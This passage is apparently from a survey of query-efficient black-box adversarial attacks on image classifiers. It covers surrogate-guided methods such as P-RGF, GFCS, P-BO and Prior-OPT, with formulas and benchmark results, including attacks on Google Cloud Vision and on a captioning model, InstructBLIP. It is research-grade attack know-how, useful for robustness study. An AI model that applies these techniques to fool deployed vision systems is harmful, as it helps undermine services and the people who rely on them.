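A surrogate may help more when the target's answers are unreliable. One defence, randomisation, resizes and pads each image at random before classifying it. The target's answers to two nearly identical queries then differ mainly because of these random changes, so the measured slope is mostly noise. The surrogate's gradient doesn't depend on the target's answers, so it is free of this noise.

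Cheng and colleagues tested randomisation and two other defences: JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and a guided denoiser, a network trained to remove adversarial changes. The table gives success rates.

| Method | JPEG compression | Randomisation | Guided denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 41.5% | 19.5% | 50.3% |
| P-RGF | 61.4% | 60.4% | 51.4% |
| RGF with tiles | 70.4% | 54.9% | 83.7% |
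| P-RGF with tiles | 81.1% | 82.3% | 89.6% |

The success rate against randomisation rose from 19.5% to 60.4%, and average queries fell from 3,259 to 2,153. Tiles alone reached 54.9%, so an attacker can get much of this gain without a surrogate. Against the denoiser, the surrogate added about one percentage point, while tiles added 33.

These attacks used a smoothed version of the surrogate's gradient, which works better against defended models. The results therefore don't show what an ordinary surrogate gradient would have achieved.

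### Averaging instead of biased sampling

P-RGF finds the best λ, but there are better ways to use v than mixing it into every direction. The slope along uᵢ is the sum of a part from v and a part from the random direction rᵢ. The attacker multiplies all of uᵢ by that sum, so the slope along v also scales rᵢ, which is unrelated to that slope, and this adds noise to every term of the estimate.

An alternative is to estimate the gradient with ordinary random directions and average the result with the surrogate's gradient afterwards. Cheng and colleagues described this method in an appendix. Dong, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks Guided by a Transfer-based Prior*, an extended version of the P-RGF work, developed it into a second algorithm:

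ĝ = μv + (1 − μ)·ĝ_R

Here ĝ_R is the RGF estimate scaled to length 1. If B is its expected cosine with the true gradient, the best weight is

μ* = α(1 − B²) / [α(1 − B²) + (1 − α²)B]

The attacker can approximate B by √(q/(D + q − 1)) without any queries. With q = 50 and α = 0.015, B is 0.0182 and μ* is 0.45, so the surrogate gets nearly half the weight. Averaging then has an accuracy of about 0.0236, compared with 0.0199 for biased sampling. Dong and colleagues found that averaging also worked better in their experiments.

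μ* never reaches 1, so this formula alone would never tell the attacker to skip the random probes. Dong and colleagues therefore set a threshold above which the attacker uses the surrogate's gradient alone. A slightly better estimate would not justify the extra q queries.

### Projecting onto the probed directions

Both methods need an estimate of α. In *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) analysed PRGF, an estimator that works without one. PRGF takes its form from earlier work on optimisation and is different from P-RGF, despite the similar name.

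The attacker makes the surrogate's gradient v and the random directions u₁ to u_q mutually perpendicular, measures the slope along each, and adds the results:

ĝ = (v·g)v + Σᵢ (uᵢ·g)uᵢ

The estimate is the projection of the true gradient onto the subspace spanned by the probed directions. Cheng and colleagues (2021) prove that no other vector computed from the same slopes has a higher squared cosine with the true gradient. The measured slope along v, the surrogate's gradient direction, also sets the surrogate's weight automatically. If the surrogate is useless at some step, this slope is close to zero and the attacker has wasted one query.

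The expected squared cosine is

𝔼[cos²] = α² + q/(D − 1)·(1 − α²)

The contributions of the surrogate and the random directions therefore add up, apart from the small correction 1 − α². The table compares three ways of choosing directions at α = 0.015 and D = 150,528.

| Directions | Root mean square cosine |
|---|---|
| Surrogate's gradient only | 0.0150 |
| 50 random directions | 0.0182 |
| Surrogate's gradient and 49 random directions | 0.0235 |

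Matching the last row's accuracy without the surrogate would take 83 random directions. The last row uses 49 random probes, and the surrogate's gradient contributes as much as another 34, which is the α²D calculated earlier. Replacing one random probe with the surrogate's gradient improves the estimate whenever α is above 0.0026. Averaging is about equally accurate, but it depends on a noisy estimate of α.

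A higher cosine should also reduce the number of steps. For smooth convex functions, the 2021 paper gives an upper bound on the remaining error that is inversely proportional to the expected squared cosine. Raising the cosine from 0.0182 to 0.0235 would therefore cut the number of steps needed to guarantee a given accuracy by about 40%. The proof doesn't cover the non-convex losses of neural networks.

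The paper's attack experiments used the previous gradient estimate as the prior instead of a surrogate's gradient. In targeted attacks on 500 MNIST digits, this reduced the median number of queries from 777 to 484. When the step size was halved, RGF needed 1,596 queries and the version with the prior needed 572. Small steps change the gradient less, so the previous estimate stays accurate for longer. This pattern matches the theory, but the experiments didn't measure how many queries a surrogate's gradient would save with this estimator.

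The estimator can also use several priors, with one query for each. Four mutually perpendicular surrogate gradients, each with α = 0.02, have a combined cosine of 0.04, and querying them improves the estimate about as much as 240 random queries would.

Even an attacker with many surrogates needs random directions to guarantee a minimum accuracy for the estimate, as *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) points out in extending such priors to label-only attacks. If every surrogate is misaligned at some step, the expected squared cosine given by the projection formula is still at least q/D with q random directions, but it can be zero without any.

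## Searching along directions, subspaces and loss values taken from surrogates

P-RGF adds a surrogate's gradient to random directions that can point anywhere in the space of possible images. Other attacks rely more heavily on the surrogate. Some probe only along surrogate gradients, and some also use the gradients of labels the attack is not aiming at. Another uses the surrogate's loss values to decide which images to query.

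### Sampling mostly inside a subspace

Combining a few directions in every possible way gives a subspace. Four surrogate gradients, for example, span a four-dimensional subspace of the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet picture. Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Guided evolutionary strategies*, draw part of each probe from such a subspace and the rest from the whole space:

u = √(a/D)·r + √((1 − a)/k)·U·s

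The columns of U are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the surrogate gradients. The vectors r and s contain Gaussian noise and have D and k entries, respectively. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the sampling that goes to the whole space. As in NES, the attacker tests each direction forwards and backwards. When a = 1, the method is NES. With a single surrogate gradient, it spreads its probes in the same proportions as P-RGF.

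The average estimate is the true gradient multiplied by the matrix (a/D)·I + ((1 − a)/k)·UUᵀ, up to a scale factor. The matrix shrinks the part of the gradient outside the subspace much more than the part inside, but reverses neither. The average step therefore still raises the loss, even with a bad surrogate, as long as a is above zero.

The best value of a depends on ρ, the cosine between the true gradient and its projection onto the subspace. Maheswaranathan and colleagues derived two limits on ρ for an estimate made from one pair of queries. The attacker should ignore the subspace when ρ is below √(k/D) and sample only inside it when ρ is above √((k + 4)/(D + 4)). With four surrogates and a 224-pixel image, the limits are 0.0052 and 0.0073. The four surrogate gradients in the earlier example, with α = 0.02 each, give ρ = 0.04, so a single estimate is most accurate when every probe stays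 inside their span.

Guided evolutionary strategies is a general optimisation method designed for problems, such as meta-learning, where the exact gradient is hard to compute. The paper that introduced it uses a = 1/2 in all its experiments because ρ is usually unknown.

### Subspace Attack

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Subspace Attack*, dropped the random part altogether. If v₁ to v_m are the loss gradients of m surrogates at the current image, the search direction is

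u = Σᵢ cᵢvᵢ, with each cᵢ drawn from a standard Gaussian

The attacker passes u to the bandit method from *Prior Convictions* in place of a random direction. Computing every surrogate's gradient at each step is slow, so the final version picks one surrogate at random and uses its gradient as u. In a test with five surrogates, it averaged 392 queries, while the full combination averaged 389, and both failed on 0.3% of images.

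The slope along u is u·g, so any part of the target's gradient g perpendicular to the span adds nothing to it. If all of g is perpendicular to the span, the slope is zero in every direction the attacker probes. The subspace changes during the attack because the attacker recomputes the surrogate gradients after each step, but the new directions come from the same networks. Yan and colleagues tested up to nine surrogates on CIFAR-10. As they added surrogates, less of the target's gradient fell outside the span and the attack failed less often.

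To get more directions from the same surrogates, the attack uses dropout, which switches off random units. In surrogates with residual blocks, it also drops whole blocks at random. Each random selection gives a slightly different network with a different gradient. The dropout rate starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point per step to 50%, so longer attacks explore more widely.

Dropout helps most when the surrogates are poor. With surrogates trained on only 2,000 images, it cut the failure rate against a CIFAR-10 classifier from 9.6% to 0.3% and the average number of queries from 519 to 392. With surrogates trained on the target's own 50,000 training images, it cut the failure rate from 1.4% to 0.2% but raised the average number of queries from 59 to 111, because good surrogates already give useful directions and disturbing them wastes queries.

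For the main ImageNet test, Yan and colleagues trained three ResNets on 75,000 images that the target models had not been trained on. They attacked 1,000 images with an l∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives mean and median queries for successful untargeted attacks, with failure rates in brackets.

| Target | Bandit attack with tiles | Subspace Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 887 / 222 (4.2%) | 462 / 96 (1.1%) |
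| PNAS-Net | 1,437 / 552 (12.1%) | 680 / 160 (4.2%) |
| SENet | 1,055 / 300 (6.4%) | 456 / 66 (1.9%) |

Targeted attacks on ImageNet, limited to 50,000 queries, failed on 0.8% of images and took 7,695 queries on average, with a median of 3,200.

### Output diversified sampling

A surrogate has many more gradients to offer than that of its loss. An ImageNet classifier computes a score for each of 1,000 labels, and each score has its own gradient with respect to the image. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, combine these gradients at random. Their method, output diversified sampling (ODS), draws a weight between −1 and 1 for each label and computes

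q = ∇(w·f(x)) / ‖∇(w·f(x))‖

where f(x) is the list of the surrogate's scores and w the list of weights. The direction q changes the surrogate's scores in a random way. An attack can use it wherever it would otherwise use a random direction in pixel space.

Take a four-pixel image of a cat and a surrogate with three labels. The table gives the gradient of each label's score.

| Label | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
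|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fox | 0 | −3 | −2 | 0 |

If the random weights are 0.5 for cat, −0.5 for dog and 0.5 for fox, the weighted sum of the rows is (1, −2, −2, 0). Dividing by its length, 3, gives q = (0.33, −0.67, −0.67, 0). Another draw of weights would give a different q, but its fourth entry would still be 0 because none of the surrogate's scores depends on pixel 4.

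Random noise in pixel space usually changes a classifier's scores very little. With VGG-19 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, Tashiro and colleagues found that ODS perturbations spread the target's outputs about ten times as far apart as Gaussian noise did. Untrained surrogates with random weights produced no such spread, so the benefit comes from what the surrogate has learned.

ODS-RGF replaces the random directions in RGF with ODS directions. Tashiro and colleagues compared it with RGF and P-RGF on 300 ImageNet images, with ResNet-50 as the target, ResNet-34 as the only surrogate and a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives average queries, with success rates in brackets.

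| Method | l2, untargeted | l2, targeted | l∞, untargeted | l∞, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 633 (100%) | 3,141 (99.3%) | 520 (97.0%) | 2,971 (25.0%) |
| P-RGF | 211 (100%) | 2,296 (97.0%) | 88 (99.7%) | 2,123 (65.3%) |
| ODS-RGF | 133 (100%) | 1,043 (99.3%) | 74 (100%) | 985 (92.0%) |

ODS helped most in targeted attacks. In a separate untargeted l∞ test, ODS-RGF averaged 78 queries with four surrogates, while Square Attack averaged 60 without any.

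### SimBA's accept-or-reject step

SimBA, introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), moves as soon as it finds one direction that helps, whereas RGF averages many slopes first. SimBA picks each direction q from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular directions and tries moving the input x to x + ηq, where η is the step length. It keeps the step if the probability of the correct label falls. Otherwise it tries x − ηq, and discards q if that fails too. This takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries per direction on average, because the first try often works.

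Since the directions are perpendicular and SimBA never reuses one, the perturbation after T steps has an l2 length of at most √T·η, where η is the step size. With η = 0.2, reaching a length of 5 takes 625 accepted steps.

SimBA succeeded in 98.6% of untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 and averaged 1,665 queries, in a test with 1,000 ImageNet images and at most 10,000 directions per image. Using low-frequency wave patterns instead of single pixels as directions lowered the average to 1,283 queries but also lowered the success rate to 97.8%. The attacks had no fixed perturbation budget, but the perturbations had an average length of only 3 to 4.

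SimBA-ODS uses ODS to draw each direction q. Tashiro and colleagues used four surrogates to attack ResNet-50 and allowed 20,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 60,000 for targeted ones. Average queries fell from 909 with wave patterns to 242 with ODS in untargeted attacks, and from 7,114 to 3,503 in targeted ones. Success rates were at least as high with ODS.

In the cat example, suppose the target's loss is its dog score minus its cat score, and the gradient of this loss is (1, 2, 0, 2). The slope along q is then −1, so a short step forwards lowers the loss and SimBA rejects it. The same step backwards raises the loss, so SimBA keeps it, after two queries in total.

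### GFCS: surrogate gradients first

ODS ignores the attacker's goal when it picks weights. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, argued that this is too cautious, since the surrogate's loss gradient usually works by itself. Their attack, GFCS ("gradient first, coimage second"), uses SimBA's accept-or-reject step but tries the loss gradient of each surrogate first. It draws ODS directions only if all of these gradients fail, both forwards and backwards, and returns to the loss gradients as soon as an ODS step succeeds. The "coimage" in the name is the subspace spanned by the gradients of all the label scores, which has at most 1,000 dimensions for an ImageNet model.

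The loss in GFCS is the score of the label that the target currently ranks second minus the score of the label it ranks first. The gradient of this loss on the surrogate is an ODS direction with weights of +1 for the second label, −1 for the first and zero for every other label. In the cat example, subtracting the cat row from the dog row gives (−2, 1, 2, 0). This direction happens to be perpendicular to the target's gradient, so a short step either way along it gains essentially nothing. GFCS would then fall back on ODS, where the draw above succeeds.

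Lord and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 2,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, a limit of 10,000 queries and the same l2 budget as in the P-RGF experiments. The table gives median queries, with success rates in brackets.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF, its own settings | 128 (99.95%) | 62 (100%) | 282 (99.25%) |
| P-RGF, ODS-RGF's settings | 48 (99.90%) | 16 (99.95%) | 90 (99.00%) |
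| ODS-RGF | 44 (99.95%) | 33 (100%) | 77 (99.95%) |
| SimBA-ODS, step 0.2 | 117 (99.45%) | 91.5 (99.65%) | 275 (95.10%) |
| SimBA-ODS, step 2 | 15 (99.65%) | 11 (99.90%) | 36 (98.50%) |
| GFCS, step 2 | 6 (99.90%) | 4 (99.85%) | 18 (98.60%) |

Much of the improvement comes from longer steps. The perturbation budget for a 224-pixel image is about 12.3, so six steps of length 2 in a straight line use nearly all of it. Lengthening SimBA-ODS's steps from 0.2 to 2 cut its median query count by a factor of about eight, and trying loss gradients first roughly halved it again. P-RGF also looks much better with ODS-RGF's settings, and on ResNet-50 it needs fewer queries than ODS-RGF.

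The ODS fallback is still essential. Without it, the attack succeeded on only 58.55% of images against VGG-16, 75.90% against ResNet-50 and 38.25% against Inception-v3. ODS becomes less important with more surrogates, and with four, the gradients alone succeeded on 80.20% of images against Inception-v3. In targeted attacks with four surrogates, more than half of the images needed ODS at some point.

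Lord and colleagues also tested whether a fixed list of good directions could replace the surrogate. They collected the surrogate's gradients over many images, extracted the main directions and had SimBA search along them. SimBA did no better with these directions than with ordinary wave patterns, and far worse than GFCS. A surrogate is therefore useful mainly because the attacker can recompute its gradient at the current image.

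### Loss values as a prior

A gradient describes the surrogate's loss only around one point, but the attacker can compute that loss at any image without querying the target model. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) introduced P-BO, which uses the surrogate's whole loss function as a prior.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results of past queries. At every possible image, the model gives a predicted loss μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is small near images the attacker has already queried. Without a prior, the predicted loss starts at zero everywhere. P-BO starts from the surrogate's loss S(x) instead, scaled by a coefficient λ:

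μ(x) = λS(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(ℓ − λs)

Here ℓ and s list the target's and the surrogate's losses at the images queried so far. K measures how close those images are to one another, and k(x) measures how close each one is to x. The second term corrects the surrogate's prediction, mostly near images where that prediction was wrong. An attack runs as follows.

1. Query ten random images within the budget.
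2. Rescale the losses to a common range and fit λ to them.
3. Use gradient steps to find the image with the highest μ(x) + 3σ(x), which favours images that look promising or that the model knows little about.
4. Query the target there, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

Step 2 limits the harm from a bad surrogate. Cheng and colleagues (2024) proved an upper bound on the total gap, over the attack, between the queried losses and the best possible loss. The bound is proportional to ‖L − λS‖, a norm that measures how large and uneven the difference between the two loss functions is. Setting λ = 0 gives ‖L‖, as in ordinary Bayesian optimisation. The best λ never gives a worse bound than λ = 0, but λ = 1 can.

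For two linear losses whose gradients have length 1 and alignment α, setting λ = 1 makes the norm proportional to √(2 − 2α), which improves on ordinary Bayesian optimisation only if α is above 0.5. At α = 0.05, the bound is 38% worse. The best coefficient is λ = α, which gives √(1 − α²) and improves the bound by about 0.1% at the same alignment.

The attacker can't compute the best λ exactly because L is known only at the queried images. P-BO picks the λ that makes the observed losses most probable under the model, which requires no extra queries. The estimate is rough when there are few data points, so the guarantee then holds only approximately.

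Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested untargeted l∞ attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a limit of 1,000 queries. The table gives success rates, then mean and median query counts for successful attacks.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 76.8%, 194 / 100 | 71.0%, 188 / 74 |
| P-RGF | 72.9%, 186 / 99 | 52.7%, 222 / 129 |
| Bayesian optimisation, no prior | 89.2%, 169 / 105 | 77.5%, 219 / 140 |
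| P-BO, λ = 1 | 60.8%, 186 / 75 | 43.9%, 223 / 115 |
| P-BO, fitted λ | 91.4%, 115 / 58 | 83.6%, 189 / 93 |

As the theory predicts, trusting the surrogate fully was worse than not using it, but fitting λ made the surrogate better than none. When the attacks searched a lower-resolution space, ordinary Bayesian optimisation improved so much that the surrogate raised the success rate by only 0.3 percentage points against Inception-v3 and 1.5 against ViT, although it still saved about 20 queries on average.

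P-BO did much better on CIFAR-10. With a Wide ResNet as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 8/255, it fooled a ResNet-50 on all 10,000 test images with an average of 15 queries, compared with 83 without the prior. The median was 11 queries, ten of which were random starting queries, so the first guided query was enough for at least half of the images. An adversarially trained surrogate helped much less, with an average of 66 queries.

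By the fifth step, the fitted λ was about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet. Even 0.4 is far higher than expected from the linear example for networks with nearly perpendicular gradients. Two networks' losses may be more similar over the whole perturbation budget than their gradients are at a single point, which would be consistent with the similar decision boundaries that Liu and colleagues plotted. However, P-BO picks images where the surrogate's loss is high, so its data are a biased sample.

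P-BO also works on models that describe pictures, if the attacker can see the probability of a chosen word in the caption. With the open model MiniGPT-4 as the surrogate and 120 photographs, it removed the main object from InstructBLIP's caption in 95.8% of cases, averaging 13 queries. Bayesian optimisation without the prior succeeded in 68.3% of cases, averaging 96 queries.

### Restricting the search or only biasing it

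Subspace Attack and GFCS restrict the search to directions from surrogates, while guided evolutionary strategies, P-RGF and P-BO only bias it toward them. For a single estimate, restriction is often better. With the 1,000 label gradients of an ImageNet surrogate, the limits that Maheswaranathan and colleagues derived are 0.0815 and 0.0817, so if the attacker samples the subspace evenly, restriction is better once the subspace contains about 0.7% of the squared length of the target's gradient.

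This rule concerns the accuracy of one estimate, but an attack takes many steps. Random errors partly cancel from step to step, while a direction missing from the surrogates may be missing every time. This is why the narrowest restrictions fail most often, as in GFCS without its fallback or Subspace Attack without dropout. Restrictions that don't involve surrogates have the same weakness. In targeted attacks, Guo and colleagues found that SimBA used a median of 4,854 queries with low-frequency patterns and 7,038 with single pixels, but the low-frequency version left about 2.5% of images unsolved after 60,000 queries.

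Widening the subspace with more surrogate directions seems to work better than adding random ones. Yan and colleagues found that adding random vectors to their surrogate gradients did not help much. Lord and colleagues blame the much weaker results of an earlier attack similar to GFCS on its use of ordinary RGF as a fallback.

On undefended networks, a subspace that covers all the label gradients seems to contain a successful perturbation for nearly every image. SimBA-ODS and ODS-RGF draw from the same subspace, but with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, SimBA-ODS failed on 4.9% of images and ODS-RGF on 0.05%. Since the subspace did contain successful perturbations, most of SimBA-ODS's failures must come from its short steps and its accept-or-reject rule.

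All of these restricted attacks used surrogates trained for the same kind of task as the target. An attacker who can't be sure of that is safer with a bias that adjusts to the target's outputs. Against ViT, for example, fitting λ nearly doubled P-BO's success rate.

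## Attacks on models that return only a label

P-BO, GFCS and the other attacks in the previous section compare the target's scores at different images, but a label-only target returns no scores. If a small change to an image lowers the probability of "dog" from 90% to 89.9%, the label is still "dog", so the attacker can't measure the slope as they could from the scores.

Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, describe the model's answer as a step function, equal to 1 if the image is adversarial and −1 if it is not. The function is flat except at the decision boundary, where it jumps. A finite difference like the one in RGF is therefore zero unless the two images it compares are on opposite sides of the boundary.

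Label-only attacks have to work close to the decision boundary, so most of them move in the opposite direction to PGD. They start from an image that the target model already mislabels, often one that looks nothing like the original, and move it toward the original while keeping the label wrong. In a targeted attack, the starting image is usually a real picture of the chosen class. Since the attacker has an adversarial image from the beginning, researchers measure progress by its remaining l2 distance from the original, called the distortion. An attack succeeds once the distortion falls below a threshold.

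### Walking along the boundary

Boundary Attack (2018) was an early attack on models that return only a label. It moves the image in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original constant, and then moves it slightly closer to the original. It keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) reports that Boundary Attack can match the best white-box attacks but typically needs hundreds of thousands of queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) attributes this to the search being blind.

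HopSkipJump (2020) uses the labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. At a point x′ on the boundary, it tests p random directions and computes

(1/p) Σᵢ H(x′ + δuᵢ)·uᵢ

where H is the step function and δ a small distance. Adding the directions that lead to adversarial images and subtracting the others gives a vector roughly perpendicular to the boundary. The attack takes a step along it, then runs a binary search between the new point and the original to find the boundary again, closer in.

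### Measuring the distance along a ray

Another family of attacks searches for the best direction instead of the best image. For a direction θ, let g(θ) be the smallest λ > 0 for which the image

x + λθ/‖θ‖

is adversarial. (From here on, g is this distance and no longer the loss gradient.) As *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains, this turns the attack into a continuous problem. Labels jump, but the distance to the boundary changes gradually as the ray turns, at least locally, and the attacker wants the direction that makes it smallest.

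A binary search along the ray finds g(θ) from labels alone. It takes 19 queries to halve an interval of length 50 until it is shorter than 0.0001, the precision that Ma and colleagues used on ImageNet. The OPT attack (2019) applies RGF to g, using this kind of search to evaluate it. With 200 directions, one gradient estimate would take about 3,800 queries.

Sign-OPT (2020) needs one query per direction because it asks only whether the distance grows or shrinks. To compare θ with a slightly different direction θ + σu, the attacker keeps the old distance g(θ) and sends the image at that distance along the new direction. If the target still gives the correct label, the boundary is further away there and the sign is +1. If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer and the sign is −1. The estimate is

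v = Σᵢ sign(g(θ + σuᵢ) − g(θ))·uᵢ

and the attack moves θ in the opposite direction.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and changing them by z₁ and z₂ gives the target model a margin of 3 − z₁ − 2z₂. Along θ = (1, 0), the margin reaches zero at distance 3. The attacker tilts the ray to (1, 0.1) and queries the image at distance 3 again. The margin is now −0.58, so the label is wrong and the sign of the change in distance is −1. A binary search would also have given the new distance, 2.51, but with about 19 times as many queries.

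Ma and colleagues derived how accurate the signs are when the q directions are mutually perpendicular. The expected squared cosine between v and the true gradient of g is

(1/D)·[(2/π)(q − 1) + 1]

Exact slopes along the same directions would give a squared cosine of q/D. With many directions, using only the signs therefore keeps about 2/π, or 64%, of that value. The paper calls this a significant loss of accuracy, but using signs is worthwhile when an exact slope takes 19 queries.

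### Surrogate weights set by hand

Brunner and colleagues' Biased Boundary Attack, published in 2019, tilts the random sideways steps of Boundary Attack toward a surrogate's gradient. The attacker computes that gradient slightly closer to the original image, where the label is still correct, and removes the part that points along the line to the original. What remains, η_S, lies in the same plane as the random step η. With both at the same length, the new candidate is

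(1 − w)·η + w·η_S

At w = 1, this is a PGD step on the surrogate. Brunner and colleagues found that values up to 0.5 generally worked well and recommended higher values for surrogates that transfer well.

The attack was tested in the targeted setting on Inception-v3 with 1,000 ImageNet images, using Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate. It also has two biases that need no surrogate. One replaces random noise with smooth, low-frequency patterns, and the other concentrates changes where the current image differs most from the original.

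| Biases in use | Success within 10,000 queries | Success within 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 33% |
| Surrogate gradient | 29% | 38% |
| Low-frequency patterns and masks | 72% | 80% |
| All three | 69% | 85% |

The surrogate added only five percentage points at 15,000 queries, with or without the other biases, and at 10,000 queries it made the combined attack slightly worse. Brunner and colleagues thought the surrogate was probably too weak, because a PGD transfer attack built on it succeeded on only 9% of images. Their entry in a 2018 competition supports this. It used two ResNets, one adversarially trained, against robust classifiers of 64-pixel images, with w = 0.5 and 1,000 queries per image. Adding the surrogates cut the median distortion from 15.1 to 9.5, and the attack came second in the targeted track.

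The biased attack also worked on commercial systems. Google Cloud Vision labelled an altered picture of a person "Bear" after 346 queries, although the perturbation was still visible. *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Brunner, 2022) reports further successes against cloud services.

A fixed w, like a fixed bias in P-RGF, cannot adjust to changes in alignment. Ma and colleagues tested the method with w = 0.3, which gives every candidate a cosine of about 0.39 with η_S, even at steps where η_S is no better than noise. The Customized Iteration and Sampling Attack (CISA, 2023) also combines a transfer attack with a label-only search, and according to Ma and colleagues, it too sets the surrogate's weight empirically.

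SQBA, the Small-Query Black-Box Attack of Park and colleagues, switches between sources instead of mixing them. Its update is

β·(surrogate's gradient) + (1 − β)·(HopSkipJump's estimate)

with both terms scaled to length 1, but β is always 0 or 1. The attack starts with β = 1. It computes the surrogate's gradient at several points between the original and an adversarial image made on the surrogate, and uses the gradient that brings the current image closest to the original without losing the wrong label. Park and colleagues take only points at least a fifth of the way along, where the gradients are nearly perpendicular to the perturbation and so run along the boundary. When the useful step size drops below a fixed value, β becomes 0 and random probes take over.

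SQBA is strongest when few queries are allowed. With 100 or 250 queries, it succeeded about five times as often as the label-only attacks Park and colleagues compared it with. The switch responds to the target, but its threshold is set by hand.

### The surrogate's gradient for the same distance

Ma and colleagues wanted to derive the weights from measurements, but first they needed the right prior. Ray-search attacks minimise a distance, so the useful prior is the gradient of the surrogate's own distance function, g_S(θ). But the attacker finds g_S by binary search and cannot backpropagate through that search.

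The solution uses the surrogate's margin. Let h(θ, λ) be the margin at the point x + λθ/‖θ‖. On the surrogate's boundary the margin is zero, and it stays zero if the ray turns slightly and the distance adjusts to match:

h(θ, g_S(θ)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to θ gives

∇g_S(θ) = −∇_θ h(θ, λ₀) / (∂h/∂λ), where λ₀ = g_S(θ)

The denominator is a single number, so the two gradients are parallel. It is normally negative because the margin falls as the ray crosses the boundary, so the gradients also point the same way. The attacker finds λ₀ on the surrogate, holds it fixed and backpropagates through h, all without querying the target. If the surrogate has the two-pixel margin from the earlier example, then at θ = (1, 0) and λ₀ = 3, ∇_θ h is (0, −6) and ∂h/∂λ is −1. This gives ∇g_S = (0, −6), so turning the ray toward the second pixel shortens the distance.

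Targeted attacks are harder because a ray that reaches the chosen label in the target model may never reach it in the surrogate. Ma and colleagues therefore use whatever label the surrogate gives one unit beyond the target model's boundary. If that is the correct label, they use the first wrong label along the ray within a distance of 200. The prior can then be based on the boundary of a class that the attacker isn't aiming for.

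### Exact slopes for priors, signs for the rest

The subspace projection estimator described earlier would measure the slope along every direction, which takes too many queries when each slope requires a binary search. Ma and colleagues' main attack, Prior-OPT, measures the slope only along the directions supplied by the surrogates. With s surrogates, each iteration runs as follows.

1. Compute the s surrogate gradients and draw q − s random vectors.
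2. Make all q vectors mutually perpendicular and of length 1 by Gram–Schmidt orthonormalisation, which subtracts from each vector the parts already covered by earlier ones. The surrogate gradients come first, so they become p₁ to p_s and the random vectors become u₁ to u_{q−s}.
3. Query the target once for the sign along each random vector, add up the signed vectors, and scale the sum to a single direction v⊥ of length 1.
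4. Measure the slopes of g along p₁ to p_s and v⊥ by binary search.
5. Multiply each of these s + 1 directions by its slope and add them up. Limit the length of the result, search for the best step size and move θ.

The random vectors can share one sum because they are all about equally good on average. Surrogates vary, so each gets its own measurement.

A simpler version, Prior-Sign-OPT, uses only the sign for surrogate gradients, as it does for random directions. It needs no more queries per estimate than Sign-OPT, but it gives a surrogate's gradient no more weight than a random direction. With q directions, even a perfect prior would give an estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is only 1/√q, or about 0.07 for 200 directions.

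### How good the prior has to be

Let αᵢ be the cosine between pᵢ and the target's gradient of g, and A the sum of the αᵢ². The expected squared cosine of Prior-OPT's estimate is

A + (1 − A)/(D − s)·[(2/π)(q − s − 1) + 1]

When q is much smaller than D, this exceeds Sign-OPT's value if

A > 2s/(πD), approximately

With one prior and D = 150,528, α must exceed 0.0021 for the prior to help, which is less than the typical cosine of a random direction, 0.0026. Such a weak prior can help because Prior-OPT measures the exact slope along it, whereas Sign-OPT would use a random direction in its place and measure only the sign of the slope.

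However, the condition compares estimates with the same number of directions, not the same number of queries. With q = 200 and 19 queries per binary search, one Prior-OPT estimate takes 199 + 2·19 = 237 queries. Sign-OPT could use the extra 37 on more random directions. The table gives root mean square cosines, calculated from the formulas, for equal numbers of directions and for equal numbers of queries.

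| α | Sign-OPT, 200 queries | Prior-Sign-OPT, 200 queries | Sign-OPT, 237 queries | Prior-OPT, 237 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0291 | 0.0297 | 0.0317 | 0.0307 |
| 0.02 | 0.0291 | 0.0304 | 0.0317 | 0.0353 |
| 0.05 | 0.0291 | 0.0325 | 0.0317 | 0.0578 |

With the same number of queries, Prior-OPT needs α above about 0.013, six times the published threshold. Prior-Sign-OPT benefits less than Prior-OPT from a good surrogate, but a bad one has almost no effect on its performance.

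### Results with one to five surrogates

Ma and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on Swin Transformer, a vision transformer, using 1,000 ImageNet images and q = 200. They added surrogates in a fixed order: ResNet-50, then four transformers or hybrids (ConViT, CrossViT, MaxViT and ViT). The table gives mean l2 distortion. An attack counts as successful if its distortion is below 12.3.

| Surrogates | Prior-OPT, 2,000 queries | Prior-OPT, 10,000 queries | Prior-Sign-OPT, 2,000 queries | Prior-Sign-OPT, 10,000 queries |
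|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Sign-OPT) | 53.4 | 9.9 | 53.4 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 39.4 | 9.6 | 52.9 | 9.3 |
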